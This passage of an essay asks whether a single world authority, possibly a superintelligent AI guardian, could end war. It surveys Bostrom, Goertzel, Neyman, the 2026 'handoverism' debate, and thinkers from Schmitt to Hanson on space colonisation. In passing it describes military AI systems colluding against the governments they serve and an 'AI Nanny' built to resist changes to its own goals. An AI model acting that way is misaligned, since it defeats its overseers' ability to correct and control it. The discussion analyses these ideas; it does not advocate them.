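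The main reply to Naam is that spreading powerful AI also spreads the means of mass killing. One of his readers, Rod Deyo, compared the result to a world with "a wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Borretti thinks AI may already be capable enough to help terrorists make a biological weapon. AI could also make an accidental pandemic more likely by letting legitimate laboratories run many more experiments on dangerous viruses at once.

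Small risks add up when many groups take them. If 10,000 groups could each make such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 per cent a year and 63 per cent over a century. Naam could answer that the same spread of AI would improve vaccines and detection. If these made each catastrophe a hundred times less likely, the risk over the century would fall to about 1 per cent. So the choice depends partly on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, which nobody knows yet.

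Several AI powers would also keep competing, with reason to arm against each other and to strike first. Cotra points out that keeping several companies level tightens the race and leaves each less time to make its systems safe. AIs trained in similar ways may also be poor checks on one another. She warns that the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate against both governments, as they do in *AI 2027*.

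Cotra therefore prefers two other remedies. Companies would have to sell public access to any model they use internally, so that no company had a secret advantage. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and outside inspectors would check that they had. Both remedies would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. They would do less to stop a head of government who could change the law or control the inspectors, and nonplus thinks most of the danger comes from heads of government.

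A single world power would reduce the risk of wars and accidents, many of which people could recover from, but they might never recover from a bad world government. That is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence before creating a singleton than before creating another state, though it is not decisive, because a world with several powers could also destroy itself. Caplan warns that "moderation and inaction are underrated", and that fear of some other disaster has often been the excuse for tyranny. His warning also applies to proposals for mass surveillance to prevent catastrophe.

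### Whether a world without resistance is at peace

A dictator strong enough to prevent every revolt would rule a world without battles and, by Clausewitz's definition, without war, because war requires an opponent who resists. But a government can kill a great many people who cannot fight back. Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions, though historians call neither a war.

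Conflict statistics make a similar distinction. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program records massacres of civilians as "one-sided violence", separately from armed conflicts, and excludes people a government kills in custody. A dictatorship that killed only its prisoners could therefore appear completely peaceful in the data.

John Locke would have called a permanent dictatorship a war. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who tries to bring another person under his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with that person. He described slavery as a continuation of the war between a conqueror and a captive. Hobbes also thought that war could exist without fighting, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion about absolute rule. He held that war lasts as long as people are known to be willing to fight and nobody can assure them of safety, and that a sovereign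 too strong to resist ends it.

One way to judge between them is to ask what would happen if the ruler's police disappeared for a month. If the subjects would rise up at once, the ruler has suppressed a conflict without settling it, and Locke's description is close to the truth. Tokugawa Japan was partly like this, as Chōshū showed when it helped overthrow the shogunate.

But in some versions of permanent rule nobody would rise up. Caplan observes that drugs or genetic engineering might produce people who wanted to do what their government asked, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, so the regime would need little brutality. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, described to 80,000 Hours a gentler version in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs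 decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes.

It would be misleading to call Hadshar's world a war, since nobody in it is fighting or wants to. Its people have lost control over their future, which is a serious harm of a different kind. The narrower meaning of "war" is also more useful. If all domination counts as war, then "a singleton would end war" means only that a good singleton would be good. On the narrower meaning, a permanent dictatorship could end war. It would remove the rivalry between states, leave one ruler to decide on all large-scale violence, and perhaps make people forget that anyone had ever fought a government. It could still kill more people than the wars it ended.

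## A machine guardian and human life without war

A machine with a singleton's power might use it for little except stopping wars, whereas a dictator could use it to oppress people. Under such a machine, people would keep their countries, laws and quarrels, and lose only the ability to fight over them on a large scale. Because this is the most favourable case for a singleton, it is a good test of whether people would lose anything worth keeping if war became impossible.

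### Designs for a guardian

Bostrom describes the least intrusive guardian, a machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. He warns against picturing it as a large human bureaucracy, which tends to be rigid and to expand its own powers. The machine might even increase the variety of the society beneath it if that helped it reach its goals. But he discusses it in only one paragraph and does not explain how it would detect someone building a weapon.

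In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny...?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems all over the world and control of a large force of robots. The Nanny is meant to delay the singularity until people understand it better, but it would do far more than keep the peace. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and it would block any technology that threatened this work. It would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also strongly resist changing its own goals, and it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

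*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), by the alignment researcher Eric Neyman, proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with limited duties. It is modelled on the "night-watchman state" that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which protects people from violence and theft, preserves its own monopoly on force, and does nothing else. Neyman's ASI would play a similar role among nations. It would stop invasions, genocides and large bioterrorist attacks, but leave ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would tell the Russian government that the attack could not succeed. If Russia attacked anyway, the ASI would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

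Neyman imagines this machine at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China, when both are racing to build superintelligence and researchers have learned how to make it trustworthy. The two governments would write its duties together and inspect its training. It would then block or audit any rival superintelligence, and keep improving itself so that other AIs could safely improve too. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it if they all agreed. Neyman also wants it to prevent other permanent arrangements, such as dictatorships that rely on AI, so that people can make the biggest decisions later and with better advice.

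While such a machine operated, no state could threaten it, and no one could move a border by force without its permission. This would meet most of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. But if the major powers really could retire the machine, they would together be the highest agency, and the machine would be more like their police force.

In the autumn of 2026 these ideas reached a wider public as "handoverism". The essayist Scott Alexander defended a version of it in *Against Against Handover*. In Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handoverism from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that well-aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Parekh lists five forms of handoverism: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels,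 Night Watchman and God. According to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander seems to favour the last, in which people would ask a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" once they were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who opposes this attitude, found it common in San Francisco. One employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, as does a higher share of core staff inside them. The figure is an impression rather than a survey result, and she had lived in the city for only three weeks when she published her essay.

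A night watchman forbids a few acts and leaves the rest to people, whereas Alexander's God decides how everyone will live, so arguments against one often don't apply to the other.

### What the guardian would have to watch

Neyman thinks an invasion would be easy to detect and guesses that detecting bioterrorism is "ultimately not that hard" either. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a harder problem, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing how to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. The destructive technology would be a black ball.

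Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Atomic bombs happen to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial plant can produce. If anyone could instead have made one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, governments could hardly have banned glass, metal and electricity. A very small number of people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would want to use such a bomb even if it killed them.

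Ordinary policing works mostly after a crime. The threat of prison deters most people, and detectives catch some of the others before they offend again. Neither does much to stop someone who is willing to die and needs to succeed only once. If one person in a million would destroy a city, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. If police stopped 99 per cent of them, the remaining 80 would still destroy a city each. To have an even chance of saving every city, police would have to stop 99.991 per cent of them.

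Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He sees little hope of stopping invention or making everyone harmless. The remaining options are much stronger preventive policing for dangerous individuals and much stronger global governance for dangerous states, and a singleton could supply both.

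For policing, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. To protect some privacy, the software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until an investigation needed them. The Orwellian names suggest that Bostrom knows most readers will find the system oppressive.

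He calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The $140 is an assumption about what the technology might one day cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion. That was about 0.8 per cent of world output after adjusting for local prices, but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so if a guardian let them disarm, the savings would exceed the cost of monitoring.

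Bostrom accepts the obvious objection that a tyrant could use the same system. False alarms are a more practical problem. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have 800,000 false alarms a day to check while searching for about 8,000 dangerous people, who mostly do nothing unusual. A superintelligent guardian would presumably make far fewer mistakes. It could also watch without showing the recordings to any human, so people might keep their secrets from one another.

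Near-perfect enforcement could stop social change as well as crime. Homosexual acts between men were illegal in England until 1967, and some of the people who campaigned to change the law had broken it. If the police had seen everything, many of these campaigners would have been in prison. Neyman's watchman would ignore such offences, but a machine that watched closely enough to find every bioterrorist would also see them, and only its goals would stop it from intervening.

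Bostrom says only that nobody should be confident that his hypothesis is false. Vaccines, air filters and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could make a biological attack harder or less deadly without putting a camera on anyone, although they would do nothing against easy nukes. So the case for universal monitoring depends on an invention that may never come. Bostrom answers that the monitoring system would take years to build, and if people waited until the invention appeared, they might not have that long.

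The guardian would probably act against rival machines first. Borretti expects a new machine sovereign to begin by putting everyone under constant surveillance and destroying the chips that could train a challenger. Neyman hopes governments will agree to this beforehand. Without such an agreement, the guardian would have come to power through an enormous act of force, even if it later interfered with nobody.

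### Politics without enemies

If the guardian worked, it would remove the fear that makes states arm, and governments could no longer decide to fight a large war. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that ending war would also end politics. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argued that politics depends on the distinction between friend and enemy, where an enemy is a group that one's own group might have to fight and kill. A completely pacified globe would have no enemies. People could still compete and intrigue, but no community could ask its members to die for anything. Only economics, culture, law and entertainment would remain. Schmitt also distrusted wars in the name of humanity, because they treat the other side as less than human. His theory could still be true even though he joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and the theory suited a regime that relied on having enemies.

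A better reason to reject Schmitt's view is that people plainly have politics without expecting to kill each other. Danes argue about taxes, immigration and schools, and some of them lose elections over these issues. Schmitt could answer that these arguments stay peaceful because a state stands ready to suppress anyone who turns to violence. Under a guardian, the machine would take over that role. The most useful part of Schmitt's argument is his question about who would hold the frightening power of a worldwide economic and technical organisation. What the machine's duties should be would be the most important political question people had ever faced. If they could not argue about those duties and change them, Schmitt would be partly right, because that question would be closed to them.

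Banning war would also change ordinary bargaining between states. Suppose that country A controls a river worth 100, and that country B has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war for it but would lose 10 in the fighting. B would gain 30 on average by going to war, so today A has a reason to give it at least that much. Once a guardian forbids the war, A can keep the whole river. The ban would favour whichever states held disputed territory or resources when it began. A reader of Neyman's post argued more generally that war is the last resort behind today's diplomacy, so what replaces it under a ban matters a great deal.

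The guardian could send such disputes to a court and enforce the verdicts, but then it would be imposing somebody's idea of justice, which is more than keeping the peace. Neyman's own list already includes a little more than that, since the machine would also stop extortion in negotiations. It might also have to permit some wars, because China might not sign without an exception for Taiwan. And a rule against all invasions would have stopped Vietnam from driving out the Khmer Rouge in 1979. Neyman's machine would therefore itself have had to stop the killing in Cambodia, and to decide when a government's cruelty justified intervention.

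### Kojève and Strauss on the last state

The Russian-born philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, looked forward to the world that Schmitt feared. Like Wendt, he took from Hegel the idea that people fight for recognition. He believed history would end in a "universal and homogeneous state" whose citizens recognised one another as equals and so had nothing left to fight about. After the Second World War he became an official in the French economics ministry and worked on European integration.

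Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher, answered him in a debate that grew out of Strauss's book *On Tyranny* (1948). Strauss wrote that the universal state was perhaps bound to come, but that nobody could reasonably be satisfied with it. He argued that a person who wants to do something great gets little from being recognised as everyone's equal, and that a world at permanent peace leaves little room for great or noble deeds. He compared its citizens to Nietzsche's "last man", who is comfortable and no longer wants anything difficult. He expected that some people would always revolt against such a state, even if they had nothing better to put in its place.

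In a 1950 letter to Strauss, Kojève conceded that the final state would contain no human beings in the historical sense. It would contain "automata" satisfied with sport, art and sex, and it would lock up those who were not satisfied. He found a more attractive possibility after a trip to Japan in 1959. In a new note to his Hegel lectures, he wrote that the Japanese had lived for almost three centuries without civil or foreign war, and had remained human through what he called snobbery. He meant the tea ceremony, flower arranging and Noh theatre, which have no practical use but demand complete seriousness.

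Japan is a better answer to Strauss than Kojève's automata were, and the samurai who spent peacetime on study and etiquette support it. But most Japanese of the period were farmers who still had to grow rice, so the country shows only what a leisured minority can do with a long peace. Strauss's argument is also incomplete, because conquest is only one kind of great deed. A guardian that stopped conquerors need not hinder anybody who wanted to found a religion or write an epic, and would mainly disappoint people who want power over others.

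### Hannah Arendt's objection

Arendt thought politics needed other people to speak and act with as equals, but not enemies. She still opposed world government. In a 1957 essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, she wrote that a single sovereign holding all the means of violence, unchecked by other powers, would be "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny" and the end of political life as we know it. In her view, a citizen is one among other citizens, in a country among other countries. She preferred a worldwide federation in which powers limit one another.

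A night watchman would meet half of this objection, because countries would survive with their own parliaments and laws, and their citizens could still act together. But nothing would limit the watchman. Neyman suggests dividing it into separate systems that would choose an action, check that it was within the watchman's powers, and carry it out. That might catch mistakes, although systems with similar training might make the same ones. He also considers an American guardian and a Chinese guardian that oversee each other. These two would limit one another in Arendt's sense, but they could also fight, and the world would no longer have a singleton. It is hard to see how any arrangement could effectively check the guardian without creating a rival to it.

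### Courage and honour

The American philosopher and psychologist William James opposed war, but he thought other pacifists were losing the argument because they ignored what people admire in it. In *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910), he wrote that war taught hardihood, discipline and the willingness to give up private interests for the group. He thought a society devoted to comfort would lack these virtues unless something else taught them. He proposed conscripting all young men for some years of hard work, such as mining, foundry work, fishing in December, building roads and washing dishes. He saw this work as a shared fight against nature, through which the young men would pay their "blood-tax".

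Some evidence supports his view of what war provides. The sociologist Émile Durkheim found in 1897 that suicides had fallen in several European countries during their wars, and he argued that a common cause had drawn people together. Floods and earthquakes often draw people together too, however, so an enemy may not be necessary. Sweden has not gone to war with another state since 1814, and its people do not seem conspicuously cowardly or selfish. But Sweden kept conscription for most of that time and had armed neighbours, so we cannot infer from it what people would be like in a world where nobody could attack.

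James's remedy left out women, and it treated nature as an enemy at a time when this seemed harmless. A more serious difficulty is that it depended on work that needed doing. If robots could run the mines, young people whom the government sent underground would know they were there only to improve their characters. Climbers and racing drivers would still risk their lives, but mainly for themselves, whereas James wanted sacrifice for others. British lifeboat volunteers come closer to his ideal, because they go out in storms to save strangers, without an enemy or conscription. They would still have plenty to do under a guardian that prevented wars, unless it also prevented shipwrecks.

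### Work and purpose

A guardian that only kept the peace would eliminate soldiers' jobs and leave other jobs alone. The threat to work comes from what AI can do, and ten rival powers with capable machines could automate the economy as thoroughly as one. The debate about handover often treats peacekeeping and automation together because its participants expect the same machines to do both. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, said that AI would leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. In an earlier essay, Teslo complains that hardly anyone has explained how people would then remain useful to one another.

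How people fare without work depends a good deal on their circumstances. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The unemployed had all day to read, and the library had stopped charging them, but they borrowed about half as many books as before. In contrast, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found in 2020 that large lottery prizes made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. Poverty and shame therefore probably explain much of Marienthal's misery. But most lottery winners kept working, and all of them lived among people whose work somebody needed.

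In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a world in which machines do everything better than people, including what people do in their free time. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which jobs disappear, from deep redundancy, in which other effort becomes pointless too. Without jobs, people could still exercise to stay healthy and study to learn. Under deep redundancy, a drug keeps them fit, a device gives them knowledge without study, and a robot may raise their children better than they can.

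Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People might feel far more pleasure than anyone does now, and have experiences full of beauty and understanding. They could pursue activities for their own sake. They could also take on artificial purposes, as golfers do. Nobody needs a ball in a hole, but golfers accept rules that forbid carrying it there, so they have to practise. Some natural purposes would survive as well, because other people and traditions would still make demands that no machine could meet, such as keeping your promise to attend a friend's wedding.

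The philosopher Bernard Suits had already seen the difficulty in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argued that in utopia there would be nothing else to do. His main character then has a vision in which people learn that their lives have been nothing but games, conclude that such lives are not worth living, and vanish. Defenders of Bostrom can point to chess, which a great many people still play although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But chess players have other things in their lives that matter, and nobody knows how people would feel about games if they had nothing else.

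A powerful guardian could leave some tasks undone for people's sake. Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, asked the AI model Claude about this problem in a written interview. Claude replied that, as a ruler, it would try to reduce suffering that nobody had chosen, such as disease and violence, but would protect room for difficulties that people choose, such as climbing a mountain or learning an instrument. This rule is sensible, but it would deprive doctors of much of their purpose, which they find in treating suffering that nobody chose. Most people would still want the machine to end that suffering.

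### Self-rule

Some critics think the main loss would be control, even if the guardian gave people everything else. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that no machine could be aligned with humanity, because humanity has no single will and even one person has competing wishes. A permanent peace would therefore mean permanent losers, and Zhou thinks they would be right to reject it. Country B, which lost its share of the river, would be such a loser. But wars also create permanent losers, above all the people they kill. A guardian that forbade only mass violence would let B keep protesting and seeking allies. Zhou's argument is much stronger against Alexander's God, which would have to decide how everybody's wishes fit together.

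Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and so far there is little sign of it. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about several possible AI futures. According to Koenfucius, two thirds rejected a blissful life like that of well-cared-for pet dogs, with little role or control. According to the interview, six in ten opposed a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. The second result is worse for Neyman because that future is much closer to what he proposes. Answers to such unfamiliar questions depend heavily on the wording. Americans have also not had a war on their own soil for a long time, so they may value a guardian less than people in Ukraine or Sudan would.

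Supporters of handover reply that the alternatives may be worse. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes handover but agrees with this reply more than he would like. He writes that every other proposal he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, either involves something worse or would soon fail. He discusses Boaz Barak's proposal that humans stay in charge by using trustworthy AIs to monitor and restrain the others. But Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path, and he knows no good way to set or enforce the limit on the pace of progress that his approach would need.

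Leading figures in the industry have disowned the idea. In late November 2026, after Axios reported that support for surrendering some decisions to superintelligent AI was common inside Anthropic, the company's head, Dario Amodei, denied supporting a handover. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and adds that other leaders of the company have been more explicit. Executives' intentions may matter less than competitive pressure. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known as roon, who says that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations which give more of themselves to AI have kept winning.

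### A zoo with invisible bars

Zweibelson compares unnoticed captivity to a zoo with invisible bars. Most readers will find this image repellent, but it combines three separate questions: whether the people are well off, whether somebody is deceiving them, and whether they could change the arrangement.

Real zoos show that a safe enclosure can be good or bad for the animal. Most mammals live longer in zoos than in the wild, but elephants are an exception. Ros Clubb and colleagues reported in 2008 that female African elephants in European zoos lived to a median age of about 17, compared with 56 for those that died of natural causes in Amboseli National Park in Kenya. The zoos fed the elephants and protected them from predators, but evidently failed to provide something else they needed. A guardian could make a similar mistake with people if it measured their welfare only by how safe and well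 fed they were.

Deception is a separate wrong. In the book that made the night-watchman state popular, Nozick asked whether we would plug into an "experience machine" that could give us any life we liked while we floated in a tank. He thought we would refuse, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010 by asking students to suppose that their present lives were already an illusion. Almost half preferred to stay when he said nothing about their real lives, and nearly nine in ten did when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison. Part of the reluctance Nozick described may therefore be attachment to the life one already has. Still, about half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives would have given up a familiar life for an unknown one because it was real, so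 many people do care about the truth.

A guardian does not need to deceive anyone. Most people never think about the coastguard, but they know it exists and can look up what it does.

Philosophers in the republican tradition care most about the last question. Philip Pettit argues that the slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. A defender of the guardian might say that a machine with fixed goals is less like a master than like the weather, which people don't resent for affecting them without their consent. The comparison fails because people would have chosen the machine's goals, and later generations would have to live with that choice.

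| Arrangement | Are people well off? | Are they deceived? | Could they change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's background enforcer | Depends on what they do with the peace | Not necessarily | Bostrom does not say |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Yes, if it ends disease and want | No | Hardly, though it listens to suggestions and must step down within 200 years |
| Neyman's night watchman | Safer, but otherwise much as before | No | Yes, if the major powers all agree |
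| Alexander's God | Yes, if it is as good as they believed | Not necessarily | Only if it lets them |
| Zweibelson's zoo | Perhaps | Yes | No, since they do not know about it |

Neyman's watchman is the only one of these designs that clearly lets people dismiss it, and only a few governments would have that power. Each of them could veto a dismissal, so one whose country benefited from the frozen borders could keep the watchman in place against everyone else's wishes.

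## Humanity spread through space, with and without a single authority

A government that controlled only the Earth would stop being a singleton once people had settled other worlds and could act there without its permission. Its parliament and police might work as before, but it could no longer stop every threat to itself, and it would be one power among several again.

Bostrom thought the idea of a singleton was most useful for thinking about the very long run. He wrote that species that can solve global coordination problems may develop very differently from species that cannot. Two of the four problems he listed, a race to colonise space and evolution towards forms of life that nobody would want, unfold slowly. He also thought that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

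### A race to the frontier

Bostrom relied on a model of the space race by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson pictured space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A ship, which he calls a seed, lands at an oasis, and its colony builds up resources there and then launches more ships. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. Colonists differ in what they want and are free to act on it. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it.

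If the expansion lasts long enough, selection determines how settlers at the frontier behave. When a lineage can keep up with the frontier and still grow in number, some of its members can give up part of that growth for speed and pull ahead. Their descendants then become the frontier, and this continues until there is no growth left to give up. In Hanson's notation, a colony that launches *N* ships, of which one in *A* survives, founds *N*/*A* new colonies. The frontier moves at the highest speed a lineage can sustain with *N*/*A* = 1, when on average only one of a colony's ships survives to settle.

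A simplified example shows why patient settlers lose. Suppose each flight covers 10 light years at half the speed of light and one ship in a thousand survives. A colony can launch one ship immediately, and the number it can launch doubles every ten years. If it waits 100 years, it can launch 1,024 ships and expect about one to survive. Its lineage then advances 10 light years every 120 years, or at about 8 per cent of the speed of light. If it waits 200 years, it can launch about a million ships and expect about a thousand to survive, but its lineage advances at less than 5 per cent of the speed of light, so the faster lineage reaches the oases first.

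Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind try to catch up with the frontier instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. He was trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and starlight, and no aliens. In his model, a wave of settlers might have passed by long ago and missed our solar system.

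Bostrom cites Hanson's model as a prediction that, without a singleton, colonists would burn up the "cosmic commons". This slightly overstates Hanson's result, because his settlers use only the resources that support fast growth, and he concedes that slower settlers with other values might come later and use the rest. The waste also comes from the lack of property rights, so a treaty reserving unclaimed stars would help as much as a singleton if somebody could enforce it. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

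The model includes no war, because nobody attacks an oasis that someone else holds. Peaceful competition alone produces settlers who care about little except speed.

### What competition could select against

Bostrom had described a similar danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), one that does not depend on space travel. He imagined two futures in which evolution keeps producing intelligence but eliminates what people care about, contrary to the common assumption that it leads to richer and more valuable forms of life. Both futures involve minds that run on computers and can copy themselves.

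In one future, these minds save money by replacing parts of themselves with standard modules, as a firm might pay an outside accountant. Each replacement makes them more productive, but what remains at the end may not be conscious, so the economy could keep growing with nobody to enjoy it. In the other, the minds stay conscious, but those that work all the time can afford to make more copies than those that also rest, play and fall in love. Humour and dancing may have evolved partly because they show off qualities that are hard to fake, but the display would waste time if employers could test for those qualities directly.

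Small differences in reproduction add up over generations. Suppose two lineages start out equal in number, but one spends a tenth of its income on music and so makes nine copies for every ten the other makes. After 22 generations the musical lineage makes up 9 per cent of the population, and after 44 generations 1 per cent.

A singleton could tax away a tenth of the harder-working lineage's income, so that both lineages grew at the same rate. A single country could not keep such a tax for long, because its businesses would fall behind untaxed rivals abroad. Bostrom therefore argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could protect what people value.

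This assumes that the things people value are a handicap, but nobody knows whether they are. Conscious minds might be the best workers, for example. The remedy would also require somebody to decide which activities deserve protection and impose that choice on everyone, perhaps for ever.

### Hanson's case against a world government

Hanson now sees a world government as the bigger danger. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he discusses the "great filter", his term for everything that stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible from far away. His best guess is that a substantial part of the filter still lies ahead of us, mainly the risk of a stable, restrictive world government. The world's cultures are merging into a single culture that he thinks is becoming less adaptive, while governments grow larger and more capable.

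He sees four possible endings. Free expeditions might leave for other stars, and their colonies might become varied enough for cultures to compete again. A catastrophe might prevent any new civilisation from arising in the half billion years that he thinks the Earth can still support advanced life. Expeditions might leave under permanent constraints set by Earth's government. Or that government might become immortal and let nobody leave, which he considers the most serious risk.

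One reader objected that if half a billion years would give a ruined civilisation plenty of time to recover, it would also give a restrictive government plenty of time to fall. Hanson's post partly answers this by arguing that once innovation has run out, the government would not need to adapt and would only have to maintain its control of the Earth. The lock-in study by Finnveden and colleagues supports him, since they think machines could keep an institution stable for at least that long.

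Hanson's two arguments are also in some tension. In 1998 he argued that free competition among colonies would produce settlers who cared about little except speed, and now he argues that it would restore healthy cultures. Both could be true if competition is gentler far behind the frontier. They are also compatible if one cares more about whether a culture can survive than about whether it keeps the things people enjoy today, but Bostrom feared losing those things. Hanson does not promise peace either. He says that if free colonists leave, people on Earth may soon have to contest control of the planet with their "arbitrarily-strange and powerful descendants".

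### How far an order can reach

Anyone trying to govern the colonies from Earth could send orders no faster than the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second.

| Destination | Distance from Earth | An order arrives after | A reply comes back after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars at its nearest | 54.6 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |
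| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.24 light years | 4.24 years | 8.5 years |
| The far side of the galaxy | About 75,000 light years | 75,000 years | 150,000 years |

Governments have ruled across longer communication delays than those between Earth and Mars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published in August 2026, cites an observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. Light travels a quarter of a light year in three months, so by that standard one government could rule all the planets of the solar system but not the nearest other star.

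Three months is not a firm limit. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, although a letter to Madrid and its reply could take two years or more. But Spanish soldiers travelled about as fast as Spanish letters, while an interstellar fleet would be much slower than a message. If a colony at Proxima Centauri called for help and Earth sent ships at a quarter of the speed of light, they would arrive 21 years after the call.

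### Torres and Deudney on war in space

In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that such delays would leave colonised space in something like Hobbes's war of all against all. In a shorter version for *Nautilus*, Torres argued that as people spread out, natural selection and technology would turn them into many species with different minds and emotions. Their languages, religions and politics would also diverge. Some might doubt that others were conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them.

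Colonies that could not understand one another would have little reason to trust each other, and each would see the others' defences as preparation for an attack. A government on Earth can end this mutual suspicion by protecting everyone, but in space it would respond too late. Gliese 581, a fairly close star, is about 20 light years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and Earth would wait another 20 to hear that it had arrived.

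Torres did not think fear of retaliation could keep the peace either. With perhaps billions of species, a victim might not know whom to punish, and a new weapon might destroy the victim before it could strike back. A peaceful colony might therefore attack first, in case a neighbour later became dangerous. Democracies and trading partners on Earth often keep the peace without a common ruler, but Torres saw no guarantee that the colonies would be democracies or would trade with one another. Torres concluded that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable".

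In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that humanity should put off settling space for at least several centuries. *Not so dark skies*, a critical but respectful response in The Space Review, lists the six threats he identifies: war between worlds, asteroids used as weapons, weaker arms treaties, totalitarian world government, the evolution of new human species, and dangers nobody can foresee.

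Deudney expects a world government partly because colonies able to attack from space would frighten people on Earth into uniting under a strict hierarchy, which could become totalitarian. If he is right, settling space could help create a world government and also prevent it from being a singleton.

The Space Review replies that asteroids make poor weapons. They follow predictable orbits and might not pass near a chosen target for hundreds of years. Any system that tracked them would probably notice if someone changed their course. Nuclear warheads are easier to aim and hide. This answers the asteroid threat well but does little to remove the fear behind Deudney's argument, since a hostile colony might build nuclear warheads instead.

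The Space Review responds to the threat of totalitarianism by pointing out that North and South Korea have lived in similar circumstances, but only North Korea became totalitarian. This shows that an outside threat is not enough by itself to make a society totalitarian, though it could still add to the pressure.

Independent colonies could also resettle Earth after a nuclear war. They might provide the free neighboring society that Caplan thinks a totalitarian world government would lack.

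### Why distance also protects

Distance makes colonies harder to attack as well as harder to govern. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a philosophical discussion of Torres's article, points out that Hobbes's spiral needs scarce resources that both sides want and a threatening neighbour. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate meet neither condition. It also notes that Torres's main argument shows only that nobody could rule out a terrible war, not that war is likely.

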